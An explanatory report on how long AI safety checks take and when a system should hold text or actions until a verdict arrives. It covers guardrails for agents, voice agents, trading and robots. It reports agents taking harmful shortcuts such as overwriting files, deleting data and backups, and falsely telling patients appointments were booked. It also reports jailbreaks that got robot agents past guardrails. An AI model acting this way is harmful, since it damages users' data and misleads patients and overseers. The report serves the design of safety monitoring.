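| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Act at once, compensate after a failure | 400 of 500 |
| Restore an earlier state and try again | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, holding the email until the end | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 of 500 |

All the methods delivered the 500 legitimate emails, so holding messages didn't stop any of them. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels. Two other methods that held emails also let through none that should have been stopped, but their developers had to write more code for each tool.

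Holding several actions until the verdict doesn't guarantee that they will all succeed once released. Suppose the system releases a refund and then an email confirming it. If the email fails permanently, the customer has the money but no confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software outside the two services can't prevent this, because the bank and the email provider would have to agree on a shared procedure.

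Deletions are easier to delay, because a system can hide a file and erase it a week later. But the agent must not be able to shorten that delay or empty the store of hidden files. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted its data also deleted them.

The wait before an action can be very short. Software by He and Yu compares each proposed action with the company's rules and the true state of the system, which adds a median of 12.4 ms. It stopped every unsafe action in their own test. This works when the company can write precise rules, such as that nobody may shut down a database that customers are using.

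In other settings, a system can wait for the check and still let the harm through. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks that it could finish either safely or by a harmful shortcut, such as overwriting unrelated files. Without a guard, the agent finished 37.8% of them unsafely. When the best guard they tested checked each action before it ran, the agent still finished 33.3% unsafely, only two tasks fewer. The guard had judged about 80% of single actions correctly in a separate test, but it did much worse on actions taken from tasks like these. A company should therefore measure how often a check stops real harm before deciding how long to make users wait for it.

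### Text that does harm as soon as someone reads it

The system has to hold text until it has a verdict if the text could reveal another patient's diagnosis or working instructions for a poison, because withdrawing the text later can't undo the disclosure.

By default, LiteLLM's gateway holds the whole answer until Bedrock has scanned it. Developers who need a faster response can stream the text and run the scan as an audit. The audit may help the company find a fault or warn the people affected, but it doesn't prevent the disclosure.

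Holding smaller pieces of output shortens the wait, but how small they can be depends on the harm. A check for card numbers needs only a few tokens, but a check for poison recipes may need several steps at once, because each step alone can look like ordinary chemistry.

A product can also show text known to be safe while the check runs. If the assistant begins with a sentence the company wrote in advance, such as "Let me look up the details of your order for you", the customer has something to read for about three seconds, which is long enough for a 1,500 ms check to finish. The customer doesn't get the answer any sooner than with a silent wait, and may find the sentence irritating after seeing it several times.

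How much text the system has to hold also depends on who is reading. The system can show a diagnosis immediately to an employee with permission to see patient records, but not to a caller whose identity is unconfirmed. Confirming the caller's identity at the start of the conversation can therefore remove a wait from every later answer, although the system still has to check that the answer concerns the right patient.

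### Checks that need the complete answer

Some checks can only judge a complete answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says the service doesn't support streaming and customers must submit complete responses.

A check that reads only the first sentence of an answer can raise a false alarm. In an example based on one from AWS, an employee asks about parental leave, and the model begins, "Yes, you are eligible." Under the company's rules, this may be true only for full-time staff who have worked there for a year. The check would report that the answer is correct under some conditions but leaves out others. The complete answer is fine, though, if the next sentence states those conditions.

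A developer can try to split the answer into parts that the system can check separately. This works fairly well for comparing an answer with its sources. The system can look up each factual statement while the model writes the next, as SentGuard does with sentences. If the lookups keep up with the model, only the last one adds to the wait.

Checking an answer sentence by sentence finds statements that contradict a source, but it can't find what the answer leaves out. A summary of a medicine's leaflet might contain ten accurate sentences and omit the warning about pregnancy. Only a check of the finished summary can establish that the warning is missing. A product could show the checked sentences and add the warning after the final check, provided that nobody is likely to act on the advice in the intervening second or two.

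Most code testing can also happen while the model writes, but the final test cannot. Suppose a model writes ten functions, each of which takes 3 seconds to write and 1 second to test. Testing each function while the model writes the next takes 31 seconds, compared with 40 if the model stops for every test. The functions may still fail when they run together, so the complete program needs another test, and the model has nothing left to write while that test runs. All the tests also have to run in an isolated environment, because running unchecked code is itself an action that could cause harm.

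### Checks that take longer than the other work

A check that meets none of these conditions can still make the user wait if it takes longer than the work running alongside it, as with the 1,500 ms check and a 600 ms model.

*SPORK* (2026), which describes a method for starting an agent's tool calls early, gives three requirements for working ahead to be worthwhile. The system has to accept most of the early work, the early work has to overlap with other work for long enough, and organising it has to add little overhead. Safety checks usually meet the first requirement, because most requests are harmless. They fail the second more often, because there is too little other work to do during the check.

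Safety checks can also run while users type. In a simulated online shop, Ye and colleagues had fast models guess what the customer was about to ask and look up the relevant orders in advance. The models needed 2 or 3 seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message. Between 22% and 38% of the lookups were the right ones. A shop could use the same time to check which orders belong to the customer and which of them qualify for a refund. These results don't depend on the exact wording of the request, so even a slow eligibility check could finish before the customer presses "send".

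A check on the wording can't start that early, but for repeated questions the system can store the verdict and reuse it. AWS suggests this to reduce the cost of its logic check, and it would also remove most of the wait. A stored verdict is valid only while the rules, the answer and the relevant facts stay the same. A verdict on a shop's opening time can last for months, but one on a customer's eligibility for a refund may be wrong by the next day.

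The company can also shorten the wait by splitting the check into smaller ones. AWS warns that its logic check takes longer as a policy gains variables, and recommends a separate policy for each subject, such as personnel or finance. A question about parental leave then doesn't have to wait for a check that also covers expense claims. But if the system picks the wrong policy, the check ignores any part of the answer that policy doesn't cover, and can return "valid" for an answer it has hardly examined.

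If none of this is enough, the company has to choose between waiting longer, checking less thoroughly and releasing unchecked output. The last is reasonable only if the system can safely withdraw the output.

### When a person has to approve

Human approval is the slowest kind of check, and often takes minutes or hours. OpenAI's agent toolkit handles it by pausing the run. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software goes through four steps:

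1. It records a request for approval instead of running the tool.
2. It returns the request to the application together with the saved state of the run.
3. The application, usually after asking a person, approves or rejects the request.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

If the review takes a long time, the application can save the run's state and load it again later, so no program has to keep running in the meantime. The agent picks up where it stopped, and the user doesn't have to repeat the request. Streamed runs also pause partway through and continue after the decision.

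OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect. If the check is built into the cancellation tool, every agent that uses the tool has to pass it. For security work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact action the agent proposes and stopping the action if the review times out.

The system can prepare while it waits. Ye and colleagues treat a person's reply as another slow step that software can try to predict. If a manager approves nearly all refunds, the assistant can draft the confirmation and fill in the payment form before the manager decides. The time saved is small compared with the wait for approval. If the manager takes five minutes and the remaining work takes four seconds, preparing early shortens the total by just over 1%.

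Asking for approval earlier or less often saves much more time. If the first message shows that a refund will need approval, the agent can send the request immediately and gather the details while the manager looks at the case. The manager would still have to see the final amount before approving it. A company can also approve a whole class of actions in advance, such as refunds below $100, so that they need only an automated check. This changes the company's policy as well as the timing, because nobody reviews each of those refunds before it is paid.

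During a long wait, the facts may also change before the decision arrives. The customer may have cancelled the request, or another employee may have already paid the refund. Cordon, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, deals with this by checking a transaction against the user's current intention, the agent's current authority and the current rules before making it permanent. A human approval that is two hours old therefore still needs a quick automated check just before the action.

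### Deciding for one assistant

A developer can work out where to wait by asking four questions about each check:

1. Would starting the model disclose something or change something outside the system, or will the check rewrite the request? If so, wait before starting.
2. Could the text do harm once someone has read it, or could the verdict change the text? If so, hold it, in the smallest pieces that the check can judge.
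3. Could the next action have an effect that the system can't fully undo? If so, hold that action until the verdict, including any human approval, has arrived.
4. If none of these applies, run the check alongside the work and undo the work if the check fails.

A shop might use an AI assistant to answer questions, remove the names of staff and other customers from its answers, and issue refunds. In this example, the model runs on the shop's own computers, produces its first token after 600 ms, and then writes 50 tokens a second.

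The check on the customer's message takes 150 ms. The model can start immediately because the message isn't sent to another company and the check doesn't rewrite it. The system holds all text and tool calls until the check passes, but the check finishes 450 ms before the model produces any.

A second check looks for names in the answer. The system can't take back a name after the customer has read it, so it holds each ten-token piece of the answer until the check finishes. Filling the first piece takes 180 ms after the first token and checking it takes 40 ms, so the customer sees the first text after 820 ms instead of 600 ms. When a piece ends in the middle of a possible name, the system keeps those words for the next piece.

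Before issuing a refund, the assistant has to find out whether the order belongs to the customer, how much the customer paid, and whether the shop has already refunded it. Reading the shop's database changes nothing, so these lookups can run while the model writes the refund instruction. Once the instruction is complete, the software only has to compare the amount and order number with the results. If that comparison takes about as long as He and Yu's check, it delays the payment by about 12 ms.

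| Part of the job | What waits | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the customer's message | Text and tool calls | None |
| Removing names | Each piece of the answer | 220 ms before the first text |
| Refunds up to $100 | The payment | About 12 ms |
| Refunds above $100 | The payment | As long as the manager takes |

If another company ran the model, the shop might also have to mask names before sending the message, which would delay the start by a further 40 ms. The other rows would stay the same.

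For a refund of $250, the run pauses and the assistant tells the customer that a manager has to approve the payment. It must not write "I have refunded your order" until the payment has gone through. The customer can ask about something else in the meantime. When the manager approves the refund 20 minutes later, the software looks up the order again, in case somebody has already refunded it, and then sends the money.

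## How does the answer differ between healthcare calls, trading, robots and vehicles?

The shop's assistant could leave a refund waiting for 20 minutes because nothing got worse in the meantime. On the phone, a pause of a second or two feels awkward, and a car on a motorway travels several metres before even a fast guard model returns a result. The conditions for waiting are the same in these settings, but a delay has worse consequences.

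### The gap before a voice agent speaks

*Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023), a review of the research, reports that the gap between turns in conversation is typically about 200 ms, even when the speakers can't see each other. A study of 24 languages described in *Human turn-taking development* found an average of 59 ms. An unusually long gap can carry meaning, such as reluctance to agree to a request.

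People can't think of a reply in the 200 ms gap between speakers. In laboratory tests, they need 600 to 800 ms to name a simple drawing, and often a second or more to prepare a sentence. They keep the gap short by planning their reply while the other person is still talking. In one experiment that Meyer describes, people answered quiz questions about 300 ms sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question.

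A voice agent has to detect when the caller has finished speaking, transcribe the speech, start writing a reply and turn the reply into sound. Hippocratic AI sells phone agents that talk to patients on behalf of hospitals and insurers. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, by its researchers Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), allows 150 to 300 ms for detecting the end of speech and transcribing it, about 500 ms for the language model, and 100 to 200 ms for producing the first sound. The total is about 750 to 1,000 ms, not including network delays or a check on the reply.

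The company's engineers accept a slightly longer wait. *Voice, Safety, and Latency* (Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as the longest delay that still feels live, and reports that version 5 of the company's system, Polaris, takes 1.5 seconds to start speaking. By those figures, any further blocking check would have pushed it over the limit. For version 6, *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reports a delay of 278 ms to the first sentence. That probably covers only the language model, since the other steps take at least 250 ms in the company's time budget.

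A check on the caller's words has more time to run than a check on the reply, because it can start while the caller is still talking and continue during the pause the system uses to detect whether the caller has finished. In healthcare, that pause can't be too short. Muppalla and colleagues give the example of a patient who says "The thing is…", stops, and then admits to not taking a medicine. If the caller continues, the check has to run again on the longer sentence.

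### Time while the audio plays

Once the agent is speaking, the system has plenty of time. At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, a 15-word sentence lasts 6 seconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces that sentence in about 0.4 seconds. While one sentence plays, the system can write, check and prepare the next:

time for the check = playing time − writing time − time to produce the sound

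If producing the sound takes 0.2 seconds, the check has 5.4 seconds. Even GuardReasoner, which took 4.4 seconds to write out its reasoning, would finish in time. But a short sentence like "Yes, that's fine" lasts only 1.2 seconds. If a 15-word sentence follows it, the check has 0.6 seconds, which is enough for Llama Guard 3 but not for Safety Sentry.

The caller therefore only has to wait for the check on the first sentence. Uniphore estimates that holding back a whole spoken answer to check it delays the start of speech by 1 to 3 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes enough text in that time for 15 to 45 seconds of speech. Holding back only a 15-word first sentence for a 150 ms check would add at most about 0.55 seconds.

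Uniphore considers streamed speech the hardest case, because a system may already have sent 49 pieces of an answer to the speech software when a check flags the 50th. The system may still be able to keep the problem from the caller if the software can discard sound it hasn't played yet. A model writing 50 tokens a second finishes a 150-word answer in 4 seconds. By then the caller has heard only about ten words, so a check can still remove a problem in the other 140.

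Uniphore also warns that a check can miss a problem that spans two stretches of text, though a guard like SentGuard avoids this by judging each sentence in context.

### Polaris and the turn in between

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Hippocratic AI's system. A main language model leads the conversation, while specialist models follow it and look for problems in areas such as medicines, laboratory results and privacy. If the reply depends on a specialist's result, such as a database lookup, the main model waits. Otherwise it replies at once and receives the specialist's result on a later turn. The software discards results that the conversation has already moved past.

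The company still divides its checks this way. In the second part of their post, Muppalla and colleagues explain that some supervisor models block unsafe output, such as incorrect medication guidance, before the patient hears it. Others monitor the call and step in on later turns. They say this lets the company add safety checks without adding latency, but that can only be true of the supervisors that don't block. Pennic reports that version 6 has 30 supervisors and 142 further monitors, and that it plans each sentence while the previous one is playing.

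A supervisor that acts on the next turn cannot correct a mistake until the patient has replied. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, turns last just under two seconds on average, so the correction might come two or three seconds after the agent stops speaking. Whether that is soon enough depends on the mistake.

Suppose the agent tells a patient with advanced kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe, when such patients should generally avoid it. As with wrong advice on a screen, a quick correction should work, unless the patient hangs up first. A late check is therefore riskiest on the last turn of a call, so an agent should let outstanding checks finish before it says goodbye. Polaris avoids the problem by blocking wrong medication guidance before the patient hears it.

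On a healthcare call, the agent still has to check identity before it shares patient information, because a correction can't undo a disclosure. When a patient mentions chest pain, a delay of a few seconds matters little compared with the time an ambulance takes, unless the agent's first reply reassures the patient enough to end the call.

Checks on appointment booking can take much longer. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often Polaris told patients that it had booked an appointment when it hadn't. A check during the call reduced the rate from 0.49% to 0.13% of the scheduling interactions they audited. Slower checks caught the remaining cases within minutes, and staff could call those patients back, which means about 13 calls per 10,000 interactions. Calling back works because the appointment is usually days away, but it would be a poor remedy for a wrong dose.

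Polaris also uses a blocking check where a small mistake could change the meaning of a whole call. Speech recognition can confuse "no" with "now" or "five" with "fine", so when the transcript contains just one word, a second model compares similar-sounding words with the conversation so far. The check cut errors in one-word replies from 2.4% to 0.2%. It takes 100 ms and doesn't delay longer replies.

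The company's own figures suggest that the additional models make a large difference. Mukherjee and colleagues report these error rates in real conversations:

| Task | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Passing the call to a person | 7.4% | 0.07% |

These results don't separate checks that block from checks that act a turn later, so they can't show how much harm a late correction lets through.

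Independent evidence is much thinner. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, discuss an evaluation of over 307,000 simulated calls in which the advice was more than 99% accurate, with no potentially severe harm. They call the findings preliminary and say that uses such as recommending treatment need randomised trials. The newer figures also come from the company. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports 99.90% correct advice for version 6, the same as for version 4. A measure already this close to 100% may be poor at detecting further improvements, or harm from corrections that arrive late.

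### An observer that never blocks

LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes a safety check whose corrections always come late. LiveKit makes software for voice agents, and its example is a support line for a ride-hailing company. A fast model talks to the caller. After each thing the caller says, a slower, more capable model checks the caller's last ten turns for five problems, including threats, fraud and immediate danger. If it finds one, the software adds an instruction to the fast model's context for its next turn.

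This keeps the conversation fast and suits problems that develop gradually, such as a false claim, but it suits emergencies less well. A caller who says that a driver is threatening them may first get an ordinary question about the trip. If the caller then falls silent, the agent may not get another turn in which to read the instruction to alert the safety team. The observer could avoid this by alerting the team itself.

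The observer reads only what the caller says, because LiveKit considers it unnecessary to monitor the agent's replies. That may be acceptable for complaints about drivers, but on a medical call the observer would miss wrong advice from the agent, which is one of the main dangers. The example also fails open, meaning that if the slower model returns an error or an unreadable answer, the software logs the problem and the call continues.

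### Trading: a compulsory check that takes microseconds

US law requires a blocking check on automated stock trading. Some brokers used to let customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's own controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. A broker's systems must now stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks like a mistake, or if it seems to duplicate another order.

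Checking trades after they execute would be a weak substitute, because each trade has a counterparty. Exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow circumstances, such as a clearly erroneous price. Otherwise, a broker that finds a mistake has to make an offsetting trade at the current price and bear any loss.

The check can be very fast because someone at the broker has already made the slow judgement about how much credit a customer may use. When an order arrives, the computer multiplies the price by the number of shares, adds the result to the customer's running total and compares the new total with the limit. Software can do this in microseconds, and makers of specialised chips advertise times below one microsecond. Those are sellers' figures, but even a ten-microsecond check would be 15,000 times faster than a guard model that takes 150 ms.

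Some traders compete over microseconds, so they have a reason to avoid even this delay. The rule applies to every broker with market access, so a broker can't legally attract these traders by leaving out the checks.

A fast check also has to measure the right thing. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. Many of the orders would have looked ordinary individually, but together they built up very large positions. The SEC found that Knight hadn't connected the account holding those positions to automated limits on the firm's overall exposure. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule.

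Some misconduct is too complicated to catch by comparing numbers. For example, a trader may place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about demand, and the pattern appears only over many orders. Brokers look for such patterns after the trades, and the rule requires that their surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. As in Polaris, a fast check blocks the mistakes it can detect in time, and slower checks look for the rest.

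The compulsory check would hardly slow a language model that trades, since the model may need seconds to decide on an order. But if a guard model reviewed the decision first, the price could change during the review.

### When the machine keeps moving

A robot or self-driving car runs a control loop. It reads its sensors, calculates a command for the motors or brakes, sends it and starts again. If the loop runs 100 times a second, the calculation and any blocking check must together fit into 10 ms. When a command is late, the machine typically keeps using the old one.

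At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres in 100 ms. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs another *v*²/2*a*, or 56 metres, to stop. If an obstacle is 56 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately stops just in time, but one that first waits 100 ms for a check hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h.

The table applies the times measured for earlier checks to the same car:

| Check | Time | Distance travelled during the check | Total distance to stop |
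|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's rules for commands | 1.72 ms | 5 cm | 56 m |
| Llama Guard 3 | 150 ms | 4.5 m | 61 m |
| CoLaGuard | 342 ms | 10 m | 67 m |
| Safety Sentry | 1,570 ms | 47 m | 103 m |
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 ms | 132 m | 188 m |

Failing closed doesn't solve this problem, because software that blocks a command when its check times out may block the command to brake.

### Handing control to a simpler system

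Engineers often use a form of runtime assurance called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The machine has two controllers. The complex one performs better, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. The simple one may do little more than brake or hold a position, but engineers have verified it thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still prevent an accident.

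For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor could use this condition:

distance to obstacle ≥ *v* × *τ* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* is how hard it can brake, and *τ* is the longest time that can pass between measuring the distance and starting to brake. With a *τ* of 100 ms, the simple controller has to take over at 59 metres. If *τ* were as long as Safety Sentry's running time, the simple controller would have to take over at 103 metres. A slower monitor can therefore be just as safe if engineers allow for its delay, but it interrupts the complex controller much earlier.

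The simple controller also provides a fallback when the complex controller or a check on its output misses the deadline. The simple controller's command is already available, so the machine uses that instead of having to choose between an unchecked command and no command.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system of this kind, with the pilot as the complex controller. The system compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react in time, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

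Runtime assurance depends on having a safe action to fall back on. Braking is usually safe on an empty road but may cause a collision in heavy traffic. The method also works best when engineers can describe the danger with measurements such as distance and speed. A household robot may move safely while putting a metal fork in a microwave, so recognising the danger requires knowing what the objects are and what the action will do.

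### How long guardrails take in a simulated home

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guardrails against dangers of the second kind. They used a simulated robot in AI2-THOR, a virtual environment of household rooms. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, turned each instruction into a sequence of actions, chosen from 17 basic ones. The researchers used 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful ones, such as starting a fire, and disguised the harmful instructions with five kinds of jailbreak.

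They tested six guardrails. Some read the instruction before the robot made a plan, some read the finished plan, and others checked each action just before the robot carried it out. The table gives the guardrail's own running time over a whole safe task and the share of attacks that ended in simulated harm:

| Guardrail | What it does | Time per task | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
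| None | | | 48% |
| AgentSpec | Compares each action with fixed rules | 0.00 s | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Classify the instruction or plan with one model | 0.12–0.60 s | 20–34% |
| RoboGuard | Uses a language model to fit rules to the scene, then checks the plan | 7.59 s | 24% |
| MADRA | Has several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 13% |
| RoboSafe | Uses a language model to examine every action | 22.81 s | 6% |

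RoboSafe's result is much weaker than it looks because it also stopped 91% of the safe tasks. The robot completed only 11% of safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% with no guardrail. AgentSpec stopped only about 3% of safe tasks, but it missed most attacks.

A slower guardrail can prevent more of a robot's harmful actions than a faster one if it starts checking earlier. AgentSpec needed practically no time to run, yet when it stopped an attack, the run had already taken between 51% and 115% of the time it would have taken without a guardrail. By then the robot had finished planning and carried out some of its actions. The text-only version of Llama Guard, which checked the instruction, stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of that time.

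Checking before a household robot moves works because most household objects stay where they are. The robot can wait half a second for Llama Guard, or ten seconds for a debate between models, without creating a new danger. But a car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover almost 700 metres in RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds.

A vehicle can use both kinds of check at different times. A guard model can check a passenger's instruction while the car is parked, and a fast monitor can track speed and distance once it moves. If a new instruction arrives on the road, the car can continue on its approved route while the guard model checks it. If the fast monitor can't assess a situation, the car can start slowing down before the slower check finishes, if traffic allows. At 5 metres a second, the car travels 1.7 metres during a 342 ms check instead of 10, and then needs less than 2 metres to stop.
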